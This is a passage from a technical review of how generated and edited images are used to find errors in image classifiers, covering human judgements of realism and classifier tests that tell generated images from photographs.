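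These error rates are low enough that the generator's own mistakes matter. Wiles and colleagues estimate that Imagen draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is more than any of the three error rates, so many of the errors with plain prompts may be Imagen's. This is less of a problem for comparing prompts, unless a longer prompt also makes Imagen draw the wrong object more often. They give an example of such a mistake, in which a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

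The flower and the net also misled the classifier in images from other generators. In 30 images from DALL·E 2, adding a flower to the prompt raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from none to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" from none to four. Results with Stable Diffusion were similar, so the errors aren't specific to Imagen. Different generators could still share a fault, since they are trained on similar pictures from the web.

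Wiles and colleagues also used captions of ImageNet-A photographs to collect 12,332 generated images that fool ResNet-50. Of these, 78% also fooled a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, but only 39% to 53% fooled each of three classifiers pretrained on a larger dataset. The first ResNet-50 was the only surrogate used to select the images, and they show a weaker form of the selection effect seen in ImageNet-D.

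An error may appear only when several unusual features occur together. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. This gave 18,720 combinations, too many to test, so they picked 1,230 that together covered every possible combination of any three features. They generated 16 images for each description with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then ranked the descriptions by the classifier's median confidence in a wrong class. A few badly drawn minivans can distort an average much more than a median.

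One of the worst descriptions was of a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images "snowplow", although changing any one of these features alone didn't mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and near snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing.

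They had tested the method on errors they planted. They altered a CLIP classifier so that it tended to label cars as trucks when the car had a certain colour, type and background, then had the method rank all 100 combinations of these attributes. With 16 or more images per description, the method ranked the planted combination close to the top. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than versions 2 and 2.1, apparently because it followed the prompts more faithfully. Sixteen images can therefore be enough to find a strong error if the generator follows the prompt.

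### Do the same errors occur in photographs?

Wiles and colleagues looked for their errors in pictures from Google Image Search. For flies and crayfish they collected 30 pictures with a plain search and 30 with the flower or net added. They later extended the check to 36 more errors, using the first 100 results for each search and averaging over five ResNet-50s. The table shows a selection:

| Description | Wrong label | Generated images, full description | Photographs, plain search | Photographs, full description |
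|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.72% | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 1.73% | 0 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Robin in flight | Hummingbird | 7.35% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Lighthouse on a small island | Submarine | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 41.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| White, fluffy feather boa | Maltese dog | 41.7% | 0% | 0% |
| White envelope with a red dot | Ping-pong ball | 75% | 0% | 0% |

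The fly and crayfish results are suggestive, but the samples are tiny. If the flower made no difference, both "bee" errors would still fall among the flower pictures about one time in four. Chance alone would likewise produce the pattern in the four "chainlink fence" errors about 6% of the time. The robin result is more convincing because the error rate is nine times as high for robins in flight as for robins in general.

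Of the 36 additional errors, six occurred in photographs and were more common when the search used the full description. The other 30 didn't occur in the photographs from either search. Wiles and colleagues argue that 100 photographs are too few to show rare errors. That is plausible for the many errors that affected only 1% or 2% of the generated images. But six of the 30 affected at least 12.5% of the generated images, so 100 similar photographs should have produced a dozen or more such errors. For the envelope with a red dot, about 75 of the 100 should have been labelled "ping-pong ball", and none were.

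These errors may depend on how Imagen draws the scene, or the photographs may not match the description. In *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), Mechanical Turk workers judged that pictures from Bing's image search showed the requested class in the requested setting less often than generated images did. Wiles and colleagues checked the 30 pictures from each fly and crayfish search for the right animal, but they downloaded the larger sets automatically. A zero in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it's hard to believe that none of the 100 pictures returned for white, fluffy feather boas showed one.

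Errors can also be more common in photographs than in generated images. Metzen and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web, for the photographs that best matched their orange minivan, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. ResNet-50 and VGG16 each labelled eight of the remaining 16 photographs "snowplow", and the more modern ConvNeXt-B labelled six that way. VGG16 had made this error on 25% of the generated images and ConvNeXt-B on only 1%.

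Sixteen photographs is a small sample, but six errors would be very unlikely if the true error rate were near 1% (the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 65%). Someone who tested ConvNeXt-B only on generated minivans would have thought it almost immune. Metzen and colleagues don't report results for photographs of ordinary minivans from the same collection, so we can't tell how many of these errors are due to the colour, the viewpoint and the snow.

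### When the error is real but the description is wrong

Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the resulting plates. They found that the failure recurred in photographs, but that its cause was something other than the grass.

But Stable Diffusion nearly always draws empty plates, whereas the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The images therefore differed from ImageNet in two ways, only one of which came from the prompt. To separate these differences, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new word from example pictures. It leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the word's embedding until prompts containing the word reproduce the examples well. They trained one such word on ImageNet's photographs of plates and used it in place of "plate".

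With the new word, Stable Diffusion drew plates like those in ImageNet, and the classifier recognised 90% of them. Putting these plates in the grass lowered its accuracy to 75%. Asking for empty plates lowered it to 6%. Most of the original failure therefore happened because the plates were empty, and the grass caused a small part of it.

Vendrow and colleagues then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass. The classifier's answers again suggested that the missing food caused the failure. The test is small, but it is better designed than a larger image search because it varies the two suspected causes separately and keeps the plate the same.

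The bench in the pool may hide a similar second difference, such as an unusual shape or camera angle. Zhang and colleagues didn't photograph benches in pools or search for such photographs. (How to separate a faulty generator from a faulty classifier is the subject of a later section.)

### Editing real photographs with text

Editing a photograph can change one element of a scene and leave most of it the same. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) started with ImageNet photographs from 15 classes that classifiers are known to recognise partly by their surroundings. A captioning model described each photograph, and a language model changed one element of the description, such as the background, the weather or another object. Stable Diffusion then edited the photograph to match. One edit changed the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the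 sled.

The study included a control that prompt-based tests usually lack. Prabhu and colleagues also passed the photographs through Stable Diffusion without changing the description, so that any damage from the process itself would show up:

| Classifier | Original photographs | Reconstructed, no edit | One random word changed | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
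| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Reconstruction alone made almost no difference, while targeted edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points. These drops are far smaller than those on ImageNet-D, mainly because the images weren't selected for having fooled a classifier.

The control rules out damage from encoding and decoding the photograph, but not damage from the edit. An edited image contains more newly drawn content than a reconstructed one, which contains very little. FID to the original photographs was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edited images. Some edits also changed the correct label. One turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labeled "space bar". Fifteen people judged 50 of the images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the label is wrong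 for the other 5%, that could explain up to five points of the drop, which was only 4.2 to 8.0 points. Prabhu and colleagues didn't compare their edits with newly taken photographs.

Newer editing models allow much larger changes. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses the editor FLUX.2 and the multimodal language model Gemma 4 on 1,000 photographs. In each round, Gemma generates three proposals, one to change the background, one the weather and one a material or colour. FLUX.2 makes the edits, and the classifier's confidence scores show which came closest to causing an error. Gemma then generates more specific versions of the best proposal. A separate step combines proposals and keeps a combination only if it brings the classifier closer to an error.

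The search fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of the photographs and ConvNeXt on 87.2%, with at most 100 queries to the classifier per photograph. Across all eight classifiers, the success rate ranged from 77.9% to 97.7%, and successful searches needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The two classifiers with adversarial training against pixel changes were the easiest to fool. All eight are ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so the study doesn't test vision-language models as targets.

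These success rates depend on Gemma's labels, which no people checked. An image counts only if Gemma labels the main object as unchanged and the edit as plausible. Relying on these labels matters most for changes of material and colour, because colour is sometimes part of what defines a class. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a purple howler monkey, an animal that is almost always black or red. Song, Go and Jung used a rule that works better. They counted an attack as failed if the classifier predicted a class mentioned in the prompt, so the search could not succeed simply by adding a second object.

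Song, Go and Jung also tested whether a successful prompt works on other photographs of the same class. They applied the prompts unchanged to 21,500 new photographs from 430 classes and ran eleven classifiers on the results. On average, the classifiers misclassified 42% to 44% of the edited photographs, depending on which classifier the search had used. They conclude that classifiers have reusable weaknesses to certain kinds of scene.

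The 42% to 44% includes errors that the prompts did not cause, because it counts every edited photograph that a classifier got wrong, even if the classifier had also got the original wrong. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs and misclassified 47% to 50% of those edited with the reused prompts, so up to half of its errors may have been there before the edit. Prompts from a simpler version of the method, without the guided search, produced average error rates of 27% to 31%, so the search added roughly 12 to 15 points.

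If a prompt causes errors on many photographs, the classifiers may handle heavy fog badly, for example, or they may handle FLUX.2's version of fog badly. Passing the photographs through FLUX.2 without changing the scene, as Prabhu and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion, would show how much the editor alone contributes to the errors. Photographing the same objects in real fog would be a more direct test, and it wouldn't be hard for common objects.

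## Do people find the misclassified images realistic?

People can often name the object in a misclassified image but still notice that the image isn't an ordinary photograph. In the most careful test so far, people easily distinguished photographs altered by six different attacks from unaltered ones. Whether this matters depends on what the images are used to prove.

### Recognising the object and believing the photograph

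*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) includes a Stable Diffusion picture of a guitar with slack strings. Most people would call it a guitar, though a guitarist would probably see that it isn't a photograph. A classifier that labelled it "banjo" would be wrong, even though the strings look odd.

A realistic image can also show the wrong class. Suppose a user asks for a Norfolk terrier and the generator draws a flawless Norwich terrier. People would take the picture for a photograph, and a classifier that answers "Norwich terrier" would be right.

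Researchers need people to confirm an image's label before they can claim that a classifier mislabels a recognisable object. If they claim that an attacker could get the image past a human moderator, they also need evidence that people notice nothing odd about it. These checks don't show that the classifier would make the same error on photographs, because generated images can differ from photographs in ways people can't see, such as the faint patterns that adversarial guidance often adds.

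Judgements of realism also depend on what an image shows, as well as how well the generator drew it. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 people a set of generated pictures and asked what looked artificial. People mentioned visual flaws, such as wrong textures, lighting or blur, and problems with content, such as bad anatomy, impossible physics or an unusual scene. A real photograph of a bench in a swimming pool might therefore look fake to some people. This means a realism test penalises the unusual scenes that ImageNet-D was built to contain.

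### Do people confirm the intended label?

In the GAN studies, the share of misclassified images that people assigned to the intended class ranged from about two thirds to 99%. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different searches and asked people different questions. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on several kinds of generator in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

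The search starts from a latent code whose image the classifier labels correctly. It makes 25 slightly different codes, keeps the 10 whose images bring the classifier closest to an error, and mixes and alters these to make the next 25. It stops at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. Two people then judged each image, choosing a class from a list or answering that the image showed nothing of the right kind. An image counted as valid only if both assessors agreed that it was. The table shows the results for the larger of two mutation sizes:

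| Task | Generator | Misclassified images | Valid images | Valid images with the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
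| ImageNet pizzas | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, did better than the GAN on everything except digits. People recognised an object in 82 of its 87 misclassified teddy bear images, but only 46 still looked like teddy bears to them. The classifier may have been right about the other 36.

These rates don't apply to diffusion models in general. Maryam and colleagues used a guidance strength of 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 for the altered ones. Weaker guidance makes Stable Diffusion follow the prompt less closely, which may have turned some of the teddy bears into other objects.

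The quality of the classifier also matters. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes an earlier human assessment in which images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid if the classifier was good. Zhao et al. and Dunn et al. found much the same with GANs.

### How SCOOTER tests realism

Many papers on unrestricted attacks call their images natural or imperceptible based on automatic scores or a small survey. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tests such claims with a stricter definition and a larger study.

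Their definition starts from a photograph x that has one correct label, which the classifier gets right. An altered version x′ counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if

1. people most often give x′ the same label as x,
2. the classifier gives x′ a different label, and
3. people's average rating of how real x′ looks is within 0.2 points of their average rating of photographs from the same source.

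Ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images are compared with ImageNet photographs rather than an ideal of photorealism, because many ImageNet pictures are grainy or badly lit. The definition is narrower than Song and colleagues', which needs no starting photograph and sets no numerical limit on realism.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and accepted only those who said that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants then had to pass two checks:

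- They had to answer correctly on all five colour-vision plates, most of which hide a digit among coloured dots.
- They had to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs.

Those who passed rated 50 untouched photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. People who failed two of the six were excluded. With this screening, only 74 of the 128 people invited to the first experiment supplied usable ratings. Many failed the colour test by naming a digit on the plate that had none, which suggests inattention more than poor colour vision.

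The six experiments together had 346 usable participants. They gave about 34,600 ratings, drawn from 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered ones.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered photographs are close. An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because it checks only whether the averages differ, so a small, noisy study could find no significant difference and make a clumsy attack look imperceptible. In the equivalence test, an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 in either direction. They based the 0.2 on how much the average for real photographs varied when they repeatedly drew smaller groups from their first three sets of participants.

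### All six attacks were visible

Three of the six attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, alter the photograph with diffusion models. All six targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | Photographs that it made the classifier mislabel | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Difference |
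|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every attack failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't prove that the two sets differ, but even the smallest difference was more than five times the tolerance, so there is little doubt that people saw the alterations.

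NCF often added conspicuous colours across the whole picture, and DiffAttack often left textures too smooth or garbled any writing. AdvPP was the most convincing, and mainly sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. It made participants less sure about the untouched photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59. These participants took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the first four experiments.

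Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is. But across their six attacks, those that fooled the classifier most often generally looked least real, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between success rate and the average rating of the altered pictures. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but attacks that reliably fool the classifier may need to change the pictures more.

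The study made it hard for altered pictures to pass as real. Participants had just read about common kinds of alteration, and half of the pictures they rated were altered, so they were more alert than someone scrolling through a website. The classifier's adversarial training also probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would have required. Fazlija and colleagues found almost no relation between how convincing a picture was and how many of four ordinary classifiers it fooled, but this doesn't show how visible the attacks would have been if they had targeted an ordinary classifier.

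The study also didn't ask people what the pictures showed, so it didn't test the first part of its definition. This matters most for ACA, which produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original and often draws the main object abstractly.

For generated images, SCOOTER's main limitation is that it covers only edited photographs and excludes images made from scratch. Its results therefore don't directly show whether people find Song and colleagues' GAN digits, NatADiff's tigers or the bench in the pool realistic. Researchers could adapt it fairly easily, though, because the rating test compares two groups of pictures and doesn't need matched pairs. They would use the intended label in place of the original photograph's label.

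### Can a program replace the human judges?

One SCOOTER experiment costs about £215. Fazlija and colleagues also gave the pictures to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with much the same instructions, which would cost less than $5 per attack. It gave a positive rating to 95.8% of the real photographs. The share of altered pictures that it rated negatively varied much more:

| Attack | Average rating by GPT-4o | Altered pictures rated negatively |
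|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o can therefore serve as a first screen for visible attacks. It seldom flags real photographs, so an attack that it flags on most pictures is probably visible to people too. But an attack that it does not flag may still be visible, as AdvPP was. Newer models may do better. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, the best models of 2026 beat young adults at spotting generated faces, although spotting a subtle edit to a photograph is a different task.

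Automatic quality scores did worse. Stein and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that common scores for generated images don't always match human judgement. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such scores, NCF ranked best and ACA and AdvPP worst, nearly the opposite of the human ranking. The Fréchet distance, calculated as for FID but with features from a newer network, was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP.

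Some of this disagreement probably comes from the different numbers of pictures. Fréchet distances are higher for small sets, and judging by the success rates, NCF had about 2,730 altered pictures and AdvPP about 240. Across the six attacks, larger sets generally had smaller distances, although cAdv had the second-smallest distance with the fourth-largest set. TOPIQ gives a fairer comparison because it scores each altered picture against its original, so it doesn't depend on set size. It matched people's ratings better than the other scores, but the correlation was rarely above 0.3.

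### How realistic are ordinary generated images?

Larger studies have tested whether people can spot generated images that were not selected to fool a classifier. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people correctly identified 66.9% of the photographs and 55.8% of the generated images. Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a website in 2024. The main set had 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, all showing people. Visitors correctly identified 74% of the photographs and 76% of the generated images.

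The 76% probably understates how easy such images are to spot. Kamali and colleagues picked the 450 from more than 3,000 they generated, leaving out those that looked artificial at first glance. They also excluded from the analysis any image that more than 90% of visitors got right, which removed 68 generated images and only four photographs.

They then measured the effect of picking images by hand. For 39 of the hand-picked images, they ran the same prompt at least 11 more times and showed visitors every result. The hand-picked images were harder to spot as generated than 84% of the new ones. This helps explain why Pavão's participants, who saw carefully selected Midjourney images, did little better than chance. A search for misclassified images selects for classifier errors, not realism, so its results would probably look more like the unselected images.

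Visitors also did better with more time, identifying generated images 72% of the time after one second and 82% of the time after 20 seconds. The extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work, such as a tennis racket with loose strings. Faults of this kind appeared in 59% of the difficult images that the researchers examined, but only 21% of visitors' comments mentioned them, and far more mentioned anatomy. Someone looking for odd hands could easily miss a fault in a picture of a teapot or a bicycle, so results for pictures of people may not apply to most ImageNet classes.

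Viewers also differ in how well they detect generated images. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim found that accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 24 points over 40 years. The decline was less than half as steep on computers. One group may therefore mistake an image for a photograph when another doesn't, though nearly all viewers would agree that it shows a face.

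### Dermatologists and generated melanomas

Only experts can judge the label or the realism of some images. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists looked at 100 real melanoma images and 100 generated by the GAN StyleGAN2, and said which were real. One was right 71% of the time and the other 62%.

One dermatologist identified 91% of the generated images but also called 49% of the real ones generated. The other identified 54% of the generated images and correctly identified 70% of the real ones. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the study, this low agreement suggests that the generated images share no consistent telltale flaw. But one dermatologist may simply have been much more inclined to call images generated. It's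 hard to tell which explanation is right with only two judges, both co-authors of the study.

The dermatologists weren't asked for a diagnosis, and an image can look like a real skin photograph without looking like a melanoma. Their answers therefore can't explain why a classifier recognised 98.8% of real melanomas but only 83.3% of generated ones.

### Does the image need to look real?

Dunn and colleagues, who altered BigGAN's images layer by layer, accept that even the best GANs of their time did not produce photorealistic pictures. But they argue that photorealism "is not necessary", because a classifier should correctly label any image that unambiguously shows a certain class. If people agree that a picture shows a volcano, a classifier that labels it "goldfish" has a weakness, even if the picture doesn't look real.

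I think this argument is right, though limited. People can name the object in a cartoon or a blurred photograph, and a classifier for pictures uploaded to a website will receive both, along with generated images, so it needs to handle images that look artificial. SCOOTER's results don't weaken this argument, because a photograph of a lizard still shows a lizard after an alteration gives it a strange red tint.

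The reply depends on the label being unambiguous, but Dunn and colleagues' own test required only a majority of five judges to agree, whereas Brown and colleagues' contest would require all five.

The reply also doesn't support claims about how often a classifier fails on photographs. For example, classifiers often mislabelled Imagen's images of white envelopes with a red dot, but Wiles and colleagues didn't find that error in the photographs they collected. The reply doesn't help an attacker who needs the image to pass unnoticed either, because a moderator who sees a bright red lizard can remove the picture even without knowing how the classifier labelled it.

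The argument is weakest where appearance alone doesn't determine the label. Doctors confirm a melanoma by examining tissue under a microscope, and a generated lesion has no tissue to examine. If a classifier labels the lesion benign and two dermatologists say "melanoma", the dermatologists are judging what such a lesion would probably be, so the classifier isn't necessarily wrong.

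## Can a classifier be trained to tell generated images from real ones?

Yes, and it is usually easy. A network trained on examples from one generator often separates that generator's new images from photographs with more than 95% accuracy, even when people find the images convincing. High accuracy shows that the two sets of images differ, but not how. A faint trace in the pixels, an obvious difference in content, or a difference in how researchers saved the files can each produce the same near-perfect score.

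### How the two-sample test works

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to use such a classifier as a statistical test. The researcher mixes equal numbers of real and generated images, labels each by its source, and trains a classifier on some of them. The classifier then predicts the source of the rest. If the real and generated images come from the same distribution, no classifier can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new images, as with a GAN's discriminator.

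A classifier that guesses at random is right 50% of the time on average, but its score on any one test set varies by chance. With n test images, the standard deviation of its accuracy is 1/(2√n). For 100 images that is 5 percentage points, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. For 10,000 images it is half a point, so a score of 52% would be four standard deviations above chance.

The classifier must be tested on images it wasn't trained on, because a flexible network can memorise whether each training image is real or generated. When researchers have few images, setting some aside for testing leaves even fewer for training.

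### From accuracy to a distance

The accuracy also measures how far apart the two distributions are. With p for the distribution of real images and q for that of generated ones, as before, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × the sum over all images x of |p(x) − q(x)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no image can come from both. The best possible classifier answers "real" wherever p(x) is larger than q(x), and "generated" elsewhere. On equal numbers of real and generated images, its accuracy is

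½ × the sum over all x of the larger of p(x) and q(x) = (1 + TV) / 2.

Suppose 50% of photographs and 70% of a generator's images show tidy scenes, the rest show cluttered ones, and the images differ in no other way. Then TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The best classifier calls tidy scenes generated and cluttered ones real. It correctly labels 70% of the generated images and 50% of the photographs, so its overall accuracy is 60%, which matches the formula.

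A trained classifier may fall short of the best one but can't beat it. Its accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound,

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1,

as Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show for generated data in general and *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) shows for GANs. An accuracy of 99.95% implies a distance of at least about 0.999. An accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any two distributions.

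### Diffusion models against ImageNet photographs

You, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, applied this kind of test to several strong generators. For ImageNet, they trained each classifier on 100,000 images from each source and tested it on another 50,000 from each. The generators had learned from ImageNet itself, so their task was to reproduce the same distribution that the photographs came from. The table gives the accuracy of three classifier designs:

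| The two sources | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-ViT and more images from U-ViT | 50.83% | 50.18% | 50.57% |
| ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2 (diffusion) | 99.95% | 99.89% | 98.06% |
| ImageNet and EDM2-XXL (diffusion) | 99.73% | 86.44% | 95.15% |
| ImageNet and StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 99.69% | 96.85% | 99.95% |
| U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 99.66% | 97.59% | 86.13% |
| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL (diffusion) | 74.91% | 57.35% | 59.57% |

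The first row is a control in which both sets of images came from the same generator. The classifiers stayed close to 50%, so the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.

A ResNet-50 trained to tell ImageNet photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2 misclassified only about 50 of 100,000 test images. Yet U-ViT-H/2 has an FID of 2.29, not far above the 0.99 that Hendrycks and colleagues found between two sets of ImageNet photographs. FID relies on features that a network learned for identifying objects, and these may hardly respond to a trace of generation that is irrelevant to that task.

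A GAN's generator is trained against a network that also classifies images as real or generated, so the StyleGAN-XL result may seem odd. That network has to keep up with a generator that changes throughout training. You et al. suggest that a new classifier does better because the generator it learns from has stopped changing.

A low score can depend heavily on the classifier. ConvNeXt-T separated real CIFAR-10 pictures from those of the diffusion model EDM with only 53.27% accuracy when it started from random weights, but with 98.43% accuracy when it started from weights already trained on ImageNet. These results imply distances of at least 0.07 and 0.97, respectively. With only the first result, a reader might have thought that EDM had almost matched the real data.

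### Classifiers and people find different things easy

In the last two rows of the table, the pair of models with the closer FIDs was easier to tell apart. U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2 have nearly the same FID, 2.29 and 2.27, but ResNet-50 distinguished their images almost perfectly. The classifiers often confused images from EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL, the smallest and largest models of one family, even though their FIDs of 2.91 and 1.81 reflect a difference in quality.

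You et al. gave similar tasks to nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience. Each student judged 32 pairs of images per task. The students did little better than guessing at picking out the DiT image, even with reference images from both models. On the EDM2 pairs, they did about as well as the classifiers.

For the EDM2 images, though, the students chose the image of higher quality rather than naming its source, and You and colleagues compared these choices with the classifiers' accuracy. This is still informative, since people could not reliably prefer the larger model's images if they saw no difference. But the students compared two images side by side, while a classifier judged one at a time, and only the classifiers had learned from a large labelled set. The study is therefore better evidence that people and classifiers use different cues than that people recognise a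 model's size as well as classifiers do.

A likely explanation is that people notice severe faults, while a classifier benefits most from regular ones. A small model may draw a badly deformed dog in one image and a good dog in the next. People will see the deformed dog, but that fault identifies only some of the model's images. Two models with different designs may each leave a faint pattern in every image, which people overlook but a classifier could use to tell their images apart.

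### A faint but consistent trace is enough

In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested how small a difference a classifier can detect. They made sets of copies of real handwritten digits from MNIST and gave each set a very slight blur, a little noise, a few altered pixels, or 64 shades of grey instead of 256. People can barely see the differences, but a ResNet told the copies from the originals with more than 90% accuracy in every case.

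The blurred set shows the same digits in the same handwriting as the originals, but the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.8. This is because total variation measures how reliably the best classifier can tell which set an image came from, not how much the images differ in content.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab had met the same problem with an early GAN, DCGAN. Their tests on raw pixels were almost always right, however good the generated images looked, because every generated image contained a faint checkerboard pattern. Such patterns can arise when a generator enlarges a coarse grid of numbers into a finer one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore ran every image through a ResNet trained on ImageNet and used the network's features in the test instead of the pixels. This let them rank the GANs, but it hides any difference the features don't capture.

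Traces of this kind can be present all over an image. You and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each image, too little to show most objects, and it still separated ImageNet from U-ViT-H/2 with 99.78% accuracy. When they filtered the images to keep only certain levels of detail, accuracy dropped clearly only for the coarsest level. (Whether such traces also cause recognition errors is a question for the next section.)

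### Can a generator learn to hide its traces?

A developer can train a generator to fool a particular real-vs-generated classifier. Pathak and Dufour (2023) did this over five rounds in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, using StyleGAN2 and FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces. In the first round, they trained several generators in the usual way and then trained classifiers to detect their images. In each later round, they trained new generators with an added penalty for images that the earlier classifiers detected, and then trained new classifiers.

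The first classifiers detected 99.3% of images from first-round generators, including generators they had not seen in training, but only 2.8% of images from the second round. New classifiers detected 99.6% of the second-round images. The generators had replaced their old traces with new ones. FID stayed between 36 and 37 throughout, so this had almost no effect on measured quality.

By the fifth round, new classifiers detected 85.8% of the images. Pathak and Dufour tested each classifier on generators it hadn't seen, so the score can fall because the traces vary more from one generator to the next, even if the generated faces are no closer to real ones. They suggest that the traces had begun to vary more.

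Generators trained to fool one ResNet-50 fooled other ResNet-50s almost as well, but an Inception-v3 still detected about half of their images, so different classifier designs apparently rely on partly different traces. The method failed with DCGAN on handwritten digits. With a weak penalty, the generator's images didn't fool classifiers it hadn't trained against, and with a strong one, it drew nearly the same stroke every time.

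You et al. tried a gentler approach with the diffusion model ADM, using a real-vs-generated classifier to guide each denoising step towards "real". The share of images identified as generated fell from 96.19% to 79.88%. They describe the guided images as more realistic, but the guidance could also have added a pattern that the classifier labels as real, as adversarial guidance often does. To find out, they would need to train a new classifier on the guided images and have people judge whether the images look better.

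### What remains after removing detail

If generated images differed from photographs only in a fine trace, removing fine detail should make the two sets indistinguishable. Rafi and colleagues tested this with 70,000 FFHQ photographs and equally many faces from each of three generators: StyleGAN2, a latent diffusion model, and VD-VAE, which combines random codes at many levels of detail. They altered real and generated faces in the same way, trained new classifiers from scratch for each alteration, and reported the best result of three designs:

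| What the classifier receives | StyleGAN2 | VD-VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Face shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Face shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Face shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
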